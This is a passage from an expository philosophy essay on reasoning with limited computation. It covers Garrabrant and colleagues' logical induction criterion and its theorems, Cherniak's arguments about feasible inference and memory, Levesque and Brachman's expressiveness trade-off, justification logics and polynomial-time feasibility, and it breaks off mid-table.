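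This is the best of the three answers, though it brings the theory closer to the ideal view than its supporters may like. Smithies also distinguished between judging someone and instructing her, in reply to the objection that nobody could meet his standard. The cost-based standard remains much less demanding because it takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires, but people will still often be unable to tell whether they have met it.

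Judging her from outside also requires a probability that the total is above $10,000, and it isn't obvious which one to use. She already has all forty prices, so the total follows from her evidence, and a coherent probability that it is above $10,000 must be either 1 or 0. By this standard, adding up the prices has no value, and she should pick whichever option pays more without doing the sum. We can't reply that she is unable to do this, because she can take either the bet or the $55, even though she doesn't know which pays more.

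To get the sensible verdict we have to use 0.6, which coherence forbids. Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic", and used them to analyse chess. But the theories in this section need a way to tell reasonable dynamic probabilities from unreasonable ones, and they don't provide one. Suppose she had glanced at the list and become 99% sure, for no good reason, that the total was high. She would then estimate that knowing the total was worth only 0.01 × $55, or 55 cents, and by that estimate she would be right to skip the check that could correct her. Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction describes what dynamic probabilities should be like, although it has no rule for choosing what to think about. The later theory of bounded inductive rationality applies a related idea to choices.

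## Logical induction and beliefs that no polynomial-time trader can exploit

A bettor who knew all of mathematics could win money from anyone who was unsure of a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only bettors whose bets an efficient algorithm can produce. A reasoner's beliefs meet their criterion if no such bettor can keep winning from her without limit while risking only a limited amount, so a single guaranteed win doesn't violate it.

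The logical induction criterion applies to a reasoner who never stops thinking, so it is a standard for how her beliefs develop over time.

### Prices, proofs and open worlds

The reasoner's beliefs can be pictured as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence of some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and a column for every day. On day *n* she writes probabilities next to as many sentences as she likes, and the rest count as 0. That column is her *belief state* for the day. A computer program must be able to fill in the whole spreadsheet.

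A written record of everything a reasoner believes separates her beliefs from what she could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count a long row of ones to tell whether the sum is even. The answer isn't one of the reasoner's beliefs until she has counted and entered it in the record.

Her probability on day *n* that φ is true, written P<sub>*n*</sub>(φ), is also the price at which she will buy or sell shares in φ that day, as in the Dutch book argument. If it is 0.6, the price is 60 cents a share.

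A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a finite list of proved sentences each day and never withdraws any of them. In Garrabrant and colleagues' standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner can read these lists and tries to assign good probabilities to sentences that aren't on them yet.

The list also determines how much a share could still be worth. A *world* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is *open* on day *n* (technically, "propositionally consistent" with that day's list) if it makes everything on the list true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. So exactly one of φ and not-φ is true in every open world. An open world may still turn out to be impossible. For example, Goldbach's conjecture implies the three-primes claim, but until the list establishes this, some open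 world makes the conjecture true and the claim false. Ruling out such worlds takes proofs, and a reasoner with limited time won't have found them all.

### What a trader may do

A *trader* is a rule that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that takes all prices up to and including that day's and gives the number of shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences. For example, one strategy compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". If φ is 3 cents cheaper, it buys 0.03 shares of φ and sells 0.03 shares of "not not φ". If φ is more expensive, it does the reverse.

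The formula has to be *continuous*, meaning that a tiny change in price produces only a tiny change in the order. A rule that buys at 49.99 cents and sells at 50 cents doesn't qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues need this condition because some sentences are about the prices themselves. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the reasoner prices it at 40 cents, it is true, and anyone who buys a share makes 60 cents. If she prices it at 50 cents or more, it is false, and anyone who sells a share makes a profit. A trader that switched from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would therefore profit at any price. But a continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and she can choose that price. When there is a new sentence like χ every day, a logical inductor's prices for these sentences converge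 to 50 cents (Theorem 4.11.2).

Finally, a trader is *efficiently computable*, or e.c., if a program can write out its strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. The time allowed therefore grows each day, but not exponentially. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, calls the choice of polynomial time "not crucial to the definition". A stricter limit on the traders would produce a reasoner that notices fewer patterns but needs less computing time.

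### Exploitation

A trader's *net worth* in a given world is the cash it has taken in, minus the cash it has paid out, plus the value of the shares it holds, minus the value of the shares it has sold. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true in that world and nothing otherwise. Since many worlds are still possible on any given day, a trader has many possible net worths.

A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds open on those days, never falls below some fixed floor but has no ceiling. In symbols, the set

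{ net worth in *W* after day *n* : *n* = 1, 2, 3, …, and *W* is open on day *n* }

has a lower bound and no upper bound. A sequence of belief states meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is a *logical inductor*, if no e.c. trader exploits it.

The man in the Dutch book example had credence 0.5 in a sentence φ and 0.6 in its negation. Suppose he keeps these prices and a trader sells him one share of each every day. The trader takes in $1.10 a day and, in every open world, owes $1 on exactly one of the two shares.

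| Day | Cash taken in so far | Owed if φ is true | Owed if φ is false | Net worth in every open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.10 | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 10 | $11 | $10 | $10 | $1 |
| 1,000 | $1,100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |

The trader's net worth never falls below zero and has no upper bound. A very simple program can write out the same order every day, so the trader is efficiently computable and the man's beliefs are not a logical inductor. The trader's rule does not depend on what φ is about.

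If he corrected his prices on day 1,001, the trader's winnings would stop at $100, so it would not have exploited him. If he overcorrected and priced each sentence at 40 cents, the trader would start to lose 20 cents a day. A better trader adjusts its trades to his prices. Let *s* be the amount by which the two prices together exceed $1. The trader sells *s* shares of each sentence, or buys them if *s* is negative. It gains the size of *s* on each pair and trades that many pairs, so it makes *s*² dollars a day in every open world. This is only a cent a day at the man's original prices, but the trader never loses, whatever prices he sets. He can escape exploitation only if the squares of his daily errors add up to a finite amount, so the errors have to shrink towards zero.

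Other traders can't be sure of a profit until the deductive process rules out some worlds. The woman in the earlier example priced Goldbach's conjecture at 70 cents and the three-primes claim at 50 cents. Suppose a trader sells her a Goldbach share and buys a three-primes share from her every day, taking in 20 cents, and the deductive process doesn't publish the implication until day 30. On day 29 there is still an open world where the conjecture is true and the claim is false. In that world the trader has taken in $5.80 and owes $29, so its net worth is −$23.20. Publishing the implication on day 30 closes that world. If she never changes her prices, the trader is then worth at least $6 in every open world, and at least 20 cents more each day after that, so it exploits her.

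Without the floor on losses, a gambler who doubled his bet after every loss would count as exploiting a perfectly fair market, because he wins in the end, even though there is no limit to how much he may lose first.

A trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of them is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

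### How to find prices that no e.c. trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process there is a computable sequence of belief states that meets the criterion (Theorem 3.6.1). Their proof gives an algorithm that simulates the traders and sets prices so that none of them can exploit the market.

It is easy to set a price at which a single trader dealing in a single sentence can't profit. If the trader buys 0.6 − *p* shares at price *p* (selling when *p* is above 0.6), it makes no trade at 60 cents. If it buys a share whatever the price, it can't profit at $1, since a share never pays more than that.

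For a strategy that covers many sentences, the algorithm has to find suitable prices for all of them at once. Any set of prices can be adjusted by adding to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, then raising any negative result to 0 and lowering any result above 1 to 1. Because the strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world.

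The exact prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, the trader can't gain more than $1 however long it trades.

The algorithm handles every e.c. trader by combining them all into one. There is no general test for whether a program runs in polynomial time, but the algorithm can list every pair of a program and a polynomial, and ignore a program's orders on any day when it runs longer than its polynomial allows. The resulting list contains every e.c. trader.

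The algorithm gives each trader a budget of *b* dollars and scales down any trade that could take its net worth below −*b* in an open world. Without these budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains when their trades are added up. A trader that exploits the reasoner has limited losses, so a large enough budget doesn't restrict it. The combined trader includes each trader on the list with each whole-dollar budget, and multiplies the trades of trader number *k* with budget *b* by 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>.

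With these weights, the combined trader can lose at most $2 in total. If trader 3 could exploit the reasoner with a $5 budget, the combined trader would collect 1/256 of trader 3's unlimited winnings, minus at most $2, and would exploit her too. But each day the algorithm chooses prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, so that it never wins more than $1 in all. Therefore no e.c. trader exploits her.

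The proof works because the reasoner has more time than any single trader. The polynomial limit applies to the traders, while she simulates more and more of them and then searches for prices. A trader with enough time to recompute her prices could beat her on sentences like χ. Each day it could work out whether her price for χ was just below 50 cents, and so whether χ was true. It could then buy only the true sentences and sell only the false ones, making about 50 cents each time.

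*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) describes a similar relation for asset prices, which don't depend on what is true. For any fixed trading program, some program generates prices on which the trader never comes out ahead. For any fixed program that generates prices and never leaves them unchanged, some trading program gains at every step. The side that can calculate what the other will do wins. Logical inductors can beat all e.c. traders at once because those traders are too slow to calculate the inductor's prices.

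### Beliefs in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from reasoning about unproved claims. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and they prove that ten others follow. The proofs work much like the argument about the man's two prices, showing that if a reasoner's beliefs lacked the property, some e.c. trader would exploit them.

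The price of every sentence converges to a limit (Theorem 4.1.1). Suppose the price of Goldbach's conjecture kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60. It would make 20 cents each time, and because it would never hold more than one share, it would initially risk only 40 cents.

The limiting prices are coherent (Theorem 4.1.2), so every theorem has a limiting price of 1. The reasoner therefore approaches the ideal that Smithies and Carr defend, though she is not guaranteed to have reached it by any particular day.

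When the axioms don't settle a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1 (Theorem 4.6.2). Suppose the price of such a sentence sank towards 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but its number of shares would grow without limit. Since the axioms don't refute the sentence, there is always an open world in which it is true, and the trader's worth in such worlds would also grow without limit. This counts as exploitation even if the sentence is false, because the definition requires only that possible winnings be unlimited while possible losses are limited.

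If the axioms of arithmetic don't settle Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true, because the axioms could refute it from any counterexample. But a logical inductor based on those axioms would never become certain of it, even though the deductive process would eventually confirm it for each even number. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as she sees all its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues give up this property because no computable method can have it and also be coherent in the limit.

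### How beliefs can run ahead of proof

A reasoner could become certain of every theorem in the limit by assigning each sentence probability 0 until its proof appeared and 1 afterwards. This method would eventually satisfy coherence, but it would not help the reasoner judge unproved claims. A logical inductor does better whenever the theorems follow a pattern that is easy to write down.

Suppose every sentence in the sequence φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub>, … is a theorem, and the sequence is e.c., meaning that a program can write out the *n*th sentence in time polynomial in *n*. Then P<sub>*n*</sub>(φ<sub>*n*</sub>) converges to 1 (Theorem 4.2.1, "provability induction"). From some point on, the reasoner is nearly certain of the *n*th sentence on day *n*, however long its proof is.

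For example, take a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though the axioms don't prove this for all inputs at once. The *n*th sentence says that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*. The sentence is easy to write, but proving it requires running the program. Suppose this takes until day 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The proof for input 40 then appears on day 2<sup>40</sup>, about three billion years from the start. If the reasoner has learned the pattern by day 40, she is nearly certain of the sentence on that day.

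If her prices didn't approach $1, a trader could exploit her by buying one share of φ<sub>*n*</sub> whenever its price on day *n* was below 99 cents, then waiting for the proof before buying again. It would never have more than $1 at risk, and it would gain at least a cent on every purchase. The wait may last billions of years, but the trader has no deadline and its net worth is calculated without interest. If the price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would therefore grow without limit. The same argument works for any other price below $1.

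This trader only has to write out the sentences and keep track of whether the deductive process has confirmed its last purchase; it doesn't have to prove anything. Other traders follow rules that generate falsehoods, and the reasoner needn't know in advance which rules are reliable. The unreliable traders lose their budgets, while the reliable ones gain money and can place larger trades. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the others.

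The result is stated for the *n*th sentence on day *n*, but it also covers faster schedules. If a program can list theorems efficiently, it can also list the even-numbered and odd-numbered ones separately, and the result applies to both lists. So the reasoner eventually believes two new sentences a day, and by similar reasoning *n*² sentences by day *n*.

The Ackermann function Ack grows so fast that Ack(4,4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true, and let the *n*th sentence be the claim that every even number from 4 to Ack(*n*,*n*) is the sum of two primes. Each sentence is easy to write down and has a proof, since one could check the numbers one by one. By provability induction, a logical inductor therefore becomes nearly certain, by day *n*, that there is no counterexample up to Ack(*n*,*n*), though it may still be far from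 certain of the conjecture itself.

### What to believe when there is no pattern

The theorem on provability induction doesn't help when it is hard to tell which sentences on a list are true. Let the *n*th sentence say that the digit of π in position Ack(*n*,*n*) is a 7. The positions have to be this remote because a trader can calculate the *n*th digit of π by day *n*, and would profit unless the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" was close to 0 or 1. No known efficiently computable trader can predict the digits at the Ackermann positions.

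The sentences on such a list are *pseudorandom with frequency 0.1* if a tenth of them are true in the long run, both on the whole list and in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make from it, even a rule that uses the reasoner's own prices. For example, if she prices infinitely many of them above 20 cents, a tenth of those must be true. When a list is pseudorandom with frequency *p*, the price of its *n*th sentence on day *n* converges to *p* (Theorem 4.4.2). If the reasoner kept pricing the 7s at 5 cents, a trader could buy them, collect $1 on one share in ten, and double its money on average.

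Savage suggested this principle, and it fills the gap in Hacking's and Dogramaci's norms, which let the woman strongly favour the digit 9 for no reason. A reasoner who kept favouring 9 in this way for the Ackermann digits of π would not be a logical inductor, provided those digits are pseudorandom, which Garrabrant and colleagues assume but nobody has proved.

The stronger form of the result about frequencies, Theorem 4.4.5, also covers some cases where a reasoner's track record looks bad. For example, a list might begin with a single sentence, followed by a batch of 10 that are all true or all false together, then a batch of 100, then 1,000, with a remote digit of π deciding each batch. Someone who can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of about a half. After a batch of a billion true sentences, almost every sentence to which she gave 50% will have been true, so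 she will look badly calibrated. But the criterion doesn't count this against her, because no efficient trader could have done better.

A logical inductor's probabilities change through thought alone, as Good's dynamic probabilities do, but it can't expect them to change in a particular direction. The probability it gives a sentence today is close to the probability it expects to give it later (Theorem 4.12.2). Otherwise a trader could profit by buying sentences whose prices the reasoner expected to rise. This result also concerns the long run, and it applies to efficiently computable sequences of sentences.

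### Where the guarantees stop

If two sequences of belief states differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is (Theorem 4.6.1). A logical inductor with every price on day 23 changed to 0 is still a logical inductor, since a trader can win only a finite amount in a finite number of days. The same is true if every price is nonsense for the first billion days. A person lives for about 30,000 days, so nothing she believes in her lifetime could violate the criterion.

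The definition sets no bound on how long prices can remain unreasonable, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that for provable sentences no program could calculate one (Proposition 5.5.1). Suppose a program could tell us, for any theorem, a day after which its price would always be above 0.99, and likewise for 0.999 and so on. We could then find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If φ is a theorem, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, its price has a limit below 1, so the price will eventually be lower than it could be if φ were a theorem, and we will know that there is no proof. But Church and Turing showed that no program can determine whether every sentence is a theorem. So there is no general way to tell whether the price of a sentence at 0.95 on day one million will converge to 1.

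*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a use for logical induction in which two computer programs that can read each other's code have to choose whether to cooperate. Each would do better by betraying the other, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. One known design cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. Levine points out that a program facing an unfamiliar opponent may need a degree of confidence before it has a proof, and that a logical inductor's prices would provide one. But the theorems guarantee good prices only in the long run, and a program that has to act by a certain day cannot know whether its prices have become good by then.

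The algorithm is also extremely slow. Its running time isn't well defined until someone fixes the order in which it lists traders and tries prices. To keep the traders within their budgets, it goes through the open worlds, considering only the sentences being traded. Each additional logically independent sentence doubles the number of cases to check. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. No computer can carry out that theory, but its basic idea of combining many predictors and giving the accurate ones more weight is common in statistics and machine learning. They hope logical induction will inspire practical methods in the same way.

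It is also hard to learn from the algorithm how to reason about a particular problem. It changes a probability because the old one would have let the combined trader win, which is not much like noticing a consequence and revising one's beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) admit that the mechanism is "not very transparent" and leave open the possibility of a more principled account of each step.

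The algorithm lacks the two properties that are most important in the cost-based theories. It isn't efficient, and it can't focus its computation on the claims that matter for a decision. The deductive process publishes theorems in its own order, and the algorithm prices whatever sentences the traders trade, so the algorithm would not help the woman with forty prices decide whether to add them up.

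The criterion also ignores the cost of her time. Suppose she had a new list of forty prices every day forever, and always gave a probability of 0.6 that the total was above $10,000. An e.c. trader can easily add forty numbers, so it could exploit her by buying when the total was above $10,000 and selling when it wasn't. To be a logical inductor, she would eventually have to price nearly every total correctly, even on days when knowing it would gain her only $2 and the addition would cost her $5. Savage asked in 1967 for a theory of probability that takes the cost of thinking into account, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that theirs doesn't.

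## What makes an inference feasible

Cherniak requires people to make the useful inferences that are feasible for them, meaning those their psychology lets them make. We find out which inferences those are by experiment. Garrabrant and colleagues instead count a calculation as feasible if it takes polynomial time, which we determine mathematically, and they protect their reasoner only against traders who stay within that limit.

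Multiplying two 400-digit numbers is feasible in the mathematical sense. The method taught in schools takes 400 × 400 = 160,000 single-digit multiplications, and this figure grows only as the square of the number of digits. But a person doing one multiplication per second would need about 44 hours for the multiplications alone, and would almost certainly make a mistake.

### Ranking inferences by how hard people find them

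We can know what someone believes and wants, and that she will draw some of the useful conclusions, without knowing which ones. In *Feasible Inferences* (1981), Cherniak argued that a complete psychology needs a theory of which conclusions she will draw. The core of this theory is the feasibility ordering, which, as Evnine describes it, reflects how easily and how successfully a creature typically makes each type of inference.

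People can answer a problem easily and still get it wrong, as many do with the bat-and-ball question. A single ranking of inferences by feasibility therefore has to combine ease and success somehow.

Some psychologists derive the difficulty of an argument from the difficulty of its steps. In Lance Rips's 1983 theory, people have simple rules for words such as "and", "or" and "if", and each rule has some probability of being available when a person needs it. If an argument requires three rules with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, about half of people should accept it, since 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

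Sippel (2017), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Difficult*, does something similar for words such as "all", "some" and "most". Each of his rules has a weight, and an argument's difficulty is the total weight of its steps. Sippel reports that his totals correlate well with people's success rates on arguments such as "Some linguists are semanticists and all semanticists are philosophers, so some linguists are philosophers." He based the weights partly on earlier psychological research, so the new experiments he proposes would be a better test.

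Even a single step of inference can be very hard. In Wason's four-card task, people test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and they have to see that an odd number with a vowel on its back would break it. Sippel reports that 5% of people turn over the right two cards. But in 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version about a bar, with the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The four cards showed a beer, a Coke, the age 22 and the age 16. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose the beer and the age 16, while none of them solved the version with letters and numbers.

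Both rules have the form "if A then B", and in both the right cards are A and not-B, so a ranking by logical form would give the two tasks the same rank. We could also rank inferences by subject, but the ranking would then help less with subjects that nobody has tested.

People may also understand the two rules differently, taking the drinking rule as one that people can break and the card rule as a claim that can be false. Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen, whose work Sippel draws on, argue that people have to settle on an interpretation before they can reason from it. If they are right, the 5% partly measures how many people read "if" as the psychologist does, so it is weaker evidence that the inference itself is hard.

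### Beliefs that are never in mind together

A person can also miss a very easy inference because she never thinks of its premises together. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, starts from psychologists' distinction between short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory holds about six items, such as randomly chosen words, and loses an item within half a minute unless the person repeats it. Long-term memory has no practical size limit, but only beliefs in short-term memory can serve as premises or influence what a person does.

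Suppose Jones proves *a* = *b* at one stage of a long derivation and *b* = *c* at another. Later he wonders whether *a* = *c* and can't tell. He would still agree to either equation if asked, so we don't conclude that he has stopped believing them. But if he had both equations in mind and still claimed not to see that *a* = *c*, we would suspect that he was insincere or had misunderstood us. Cherniak concludes that we apply a stricter standard to beliefs a person is thinking about than to beliefs stored in memory.

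Missing a connection like this can be fatal. Smith holds a lit match near the opening of a gasoline tank to see whether it is empty. He knows that flames ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame. Cherniak's explanation is that Smith files the match under sources of light and the danger under ways of starting fires, and he is looking for light. Many microbiologists missed a similar connection for at least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. They knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means bacteria aren't growing there, but they didn't consider that the mould might be releasing something that stopped them.

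Someone who thinks believers always draw obvious conclusions could say that Smith didn't believe, at that moment, that his match had a flame. Cherniak replies that Smith would then have to keep changing his mind, since he believed it whenever he avoided touching the tip. It is simpler to say that he believed it throughout but didn't think of it at that moment.

Although the ranking of inferences is a matter for experiment, Cherniak argues that the stricter standard for beliefs in mind applies to any creature with a memory like ours. Stored beliefs don't interact, so contradictions build up among them and useful conclusions go undrawn. A creature can repair this only while it is thinking about the beliefs. If its reasoning at those times were no better than the minimum required of its whole set of beliefs, the set would fall below that minimum.

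He gives a similar argument for filing beliefs by subject. Suppose a woman has only 1,000 beliefs. They form 499,500 pairs and about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> sets of six. Bringing each set of six to mind for one second would take her 43 million years. If she sorts her beliefs into 20 files of 50 and looks only within files, she has 24,500 pairs to consider, which would take less than seven hours at the same rate. But she would never consider the other 95% of pairs. With larger files she would miss fewer pairs, but each search would take longer.

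In his 1986 book, Cherniak concludes that an act that looks irrational in isolation can still be rational as a consequence of managing memory well. This makes it harder to say what his normative condition requires of Smith. If "feasible" refers only to the step from the premises to the conclusion, Smith should have seen the danger, but by the same standard everyone who has failed to connect two useful beliefs should have connected them. If it also covers recalling the premises, we have to excuse Smith for a very serious mistake.

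A better approach is to judge how he files his beliefs, much as Russell and Subramanian judge a whole program instead of its individual acts. A filing system that links matches to light but not to fire is a bad one for anyone who handles matches, because adding the link would take almost no memory and could save their life.

### The truth table and the age of the universe

Cherniak's other argument about feasibility doesn't depend on human psychology. He made it in a 1984 article, *Computational Complexity and the Universal Acceptance of Logic*, and included it in his book.

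In propositional logic, a conclusion follows from a set of beliefs exactly when "if those beliefs are true, so is the conclusion" is a tautology, a statement that is true in every row of its truth table. So anyone with a fast method of recognizing tautologies would also have a fast method of checking inferences. Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, proved that such a method would yield a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, so they also doubt that any method of checking inferences is both always right and always fast.

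Cherniak inferred that a creature that used only methods that are always right would often get stuck. He defended the rules of thumb that psychologists had catalogued as errors. These rules are sometimes wrong, but they are a way of "avoiding computational paralysis while still doing better than guessing".

Cherniak's example is an imaginary computer that uses a truth table to check 138 beliefs. Even if it checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, it would need 20 billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the example with 140 beliefs.

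The arithmetic is correct. If a proton is 10<sup>−15</sup> metres across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10<sup>−24</sup> seconds. Twenty billion years is 6.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds, which is enough for 1.9 × 10<sup>41</sup> rows at one row per crossing. A truth table for 137 claims has 1.7 × 10<sup>41</sup> rows and one for 138 has 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>, so 138 is the smallest number of claims that cannot be checked in that time. The table below gives the results under other assumptions, including more recent figures for the width of a proton and the age of the universe.

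| Time per row | Time available | Rows checked | First number of claims that is too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light crosses 10<sup>−15</sup> m | 20 billion years | 1.9 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 138 |
| Light crosses 1.7 × 10<sup>−15</sup> m | 13.8 billion years | 7.7 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 136 |
| A billionth of a second | 13.8 billion years | 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 89 |
| One second | 80 years | 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 32 |

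The last row is for a person who never sleeps. The imaginary computer checks about 10<sup>32</sup> times as many truth-table rows as she does, but this lets it handle only about a hundred more claims.

These figures are for truth tables, a slow way to check consistency. The difficulty depends on how many separate claims the beliefs are built from and how the beliefs connect them. If the 138 beliefs were 138 unconnected claims, such as that it is raining and that Paris is in France, anyone could see that they might all be true. Even when they are connected, the computer can stop at the first row that makes them all true, and it has to go through the whole table only if there isn't one.

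In 1999 Uwe Schöning described a faster method for beliefs that each list at most three alternatives. It makes random guesses and corrects them, and for *n* claims it needs roughly (4/3)<sup>*n*</sup> attempts to find a consistent row if one exists. For 138 claims that is about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> attempts, which would take five and a half years on a computer that makes a billion attempts a second. So the truth-table calculation shows that nobody could use truth tables to check all her beliefs, but it does not rule out checking 138 of them by another method. For the broader conclusion Cherniak has to rely on Cook's theorem and the unproved assumption that P is not equal to NP.

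### Speed at the price of a poorer language

Many everyday inferences are much easier than this worst case, partly because of the kinds of belief they start from. Suppose the man below the dam believes some plain facts, such as that it is raining, and 1,000 rules, such as "if it is raining, the dam will break" and "if the dam breaks and the gate is open, the road will flood". Each rule has one or more conditions and a single conclusion. He can go through the rules, add the conclusion of any rule whose conditions he believes, and repeat until a full pass adds nothing. He will then have every plain fact that follows from his beliefs. He can add at most 1,000 conclusions, so this takes at most about a million readings of a rule, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

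Now suppose he learns that either the dam or the bridge will fail. He has to work out what follows in each case and look for conclusions the two cases share. Ten either-or beliefs give up to 1,024 combinations of cases, and thirty give up to about a billion.

This is an example of a trade-off that *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) describes for computer systems that store knowledge. The more a language can express, the harder it can be to reason in it correctly. Often a language is more expressive because it can leave more unsaid, as "the dam or the bridge will fail" leaves open which one will. Levesque and Brachman don't think any one language is best. Someone working on an open problem in mathematics may be happy to let a program run for months, but a robot that needs to know where its umbrella is has to act sooner.

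Levesque and Brachman object to relying on the robot to do well enough on average, because nobody seemed able to describe an average case. They also don't think engineers should supply a reasoning system if all they can say is that it will probably work. They mention relaxing the standard of correctness as another option, for instance by making the program give some answer after a fixed time.

Levesque had taken a related approach in a 1984 logic that separates what a person explicitly believes from what her beliefs imply. Suppose each of her beliefs is a list of alternatives joined by "or". She then explicitly believes another such list only if it includes every alternative from one of her own lists, which a program can check quickly by comparing them. For example, someone who believes that it is raining also explicitly believes that it is raining or it is Tuesday. But someone who believes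 that it is raining, and that either it isn't raining or the dam will break, need not explicitly believe that the dam will break.

For people, nearly the reverse is true. Many reject the step from "A" to "A or B", whereas someone who missed the conclusion about the dam would seem to everyone to be reasoning badly. This is no objection to Levesque's purpose, which was to find a kind of belief that a computer can work with. But it means that an inference can take little computation for a well-designed program and be unnatural for people, or the other way round.

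### A test for logical omniscience

Artemov and Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, use polynomial time to say which theories of knowledge make people omniscient. In the usual logics of knowledge, anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White has a strategy that never loses, and anyone who knows the product of two primes knows the primes. (They credit the second example to Joseph Halpern.)

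One way to test a theory is to look at the claims it implies of the form "F is known". The theory passes the strong test if an algorithm can find a proof of F for every such claim, in time polynomial in the claim's length. The weaker test requires only that a proof of polynomial length exists.

The standard logics of knowledge almost certainly fail both tests. In them, "F is known" is written as F with one extra symbol in front, so the claim is hardly longer than F. They also imply that the agent knows every tautology. If such a logic passed the strong test, there would be a fast way to recognize tautologies, and P would equal NP. It could pass the weaker test only if NP equalled co-NP, which would mean that every tautology has a proof short enough to check quickly.

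Artemov and Kuznets then turn to *justification logics*, which replace "F is known" with "*t* is a justification for F". Suppose *s* justifies "if it is raining, the dam will break" and *t* justifies "it is raining". Then the combination *s* · *t* justifies "the dam will break". A longer argument produces a longer combination, from which an algorithm can reconstruct the proof. These logics pass the strong test because a claim to know something difficult must be long enough to include the reasons for it.

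This is a neat way to separate knowing a theorem from having a proof of it, but it doesn't limit what a person can find out. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written as a justification, would fit within the time allowed, since that depends on the length of the claim. Suitable versions of these logics also contain a justification for every theorem they prove, however hard it is to find. A defender of Smithies could accept all of this, since on his view the hard part is using a justification that everyone already has. To judge whether the woman should have found a particular proof, we still need to know how much searching she could have done.

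### How well polynomial time measures difficulty

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the efficiency of a computation matters philosophically as well as practically. He applies this idea to topics including logical omniscience, the nature of mathematical knowledge and economic rationality. He describes Cherniak's work as close in spirit to his own, and Garrabrant and colleagues credit Aaronson.

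One of Aaronson's examples is the phrase "known prime". When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. The next prime after it is also a definite number, but nobody would have said we knew it. His explanation is that we have a fast procedure for writing out the digits of the first number, but no procedure that we can prove to be fast for finding the second.

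Polynomial time has two advantages as a general standard. It doesn't depend much on the machine, because ordinary computers can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown. And an efficient procedure remains efficient when each of its steps is itself an efficient procedure. For example, a procedure with *n*² steps, each made up of *n*³ smaller steps, takes *n*⁵ steps.

The second advantage is a poor fit for people. Polynomial time is designed so that a task stays feasible as the steps add up, but a long series of inferences can be infeasible for a person even when each one is feasible. Someone who can make one inference in a minute may be unable to make a thousand in a row, because they would take her almost 17 hours and she would forget the early ones.

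The size of the exponent is also a problem. Suppose three methods solve the same task, and a computer performs a billion steps a second.

| Length of the question, *n* | Method taking *n*² steps | Method taking *n*<sup>10</sup> steps | Method taking 2<sup>*n*/10</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Under a microsecond | 10 seconds | Under a microsecond |
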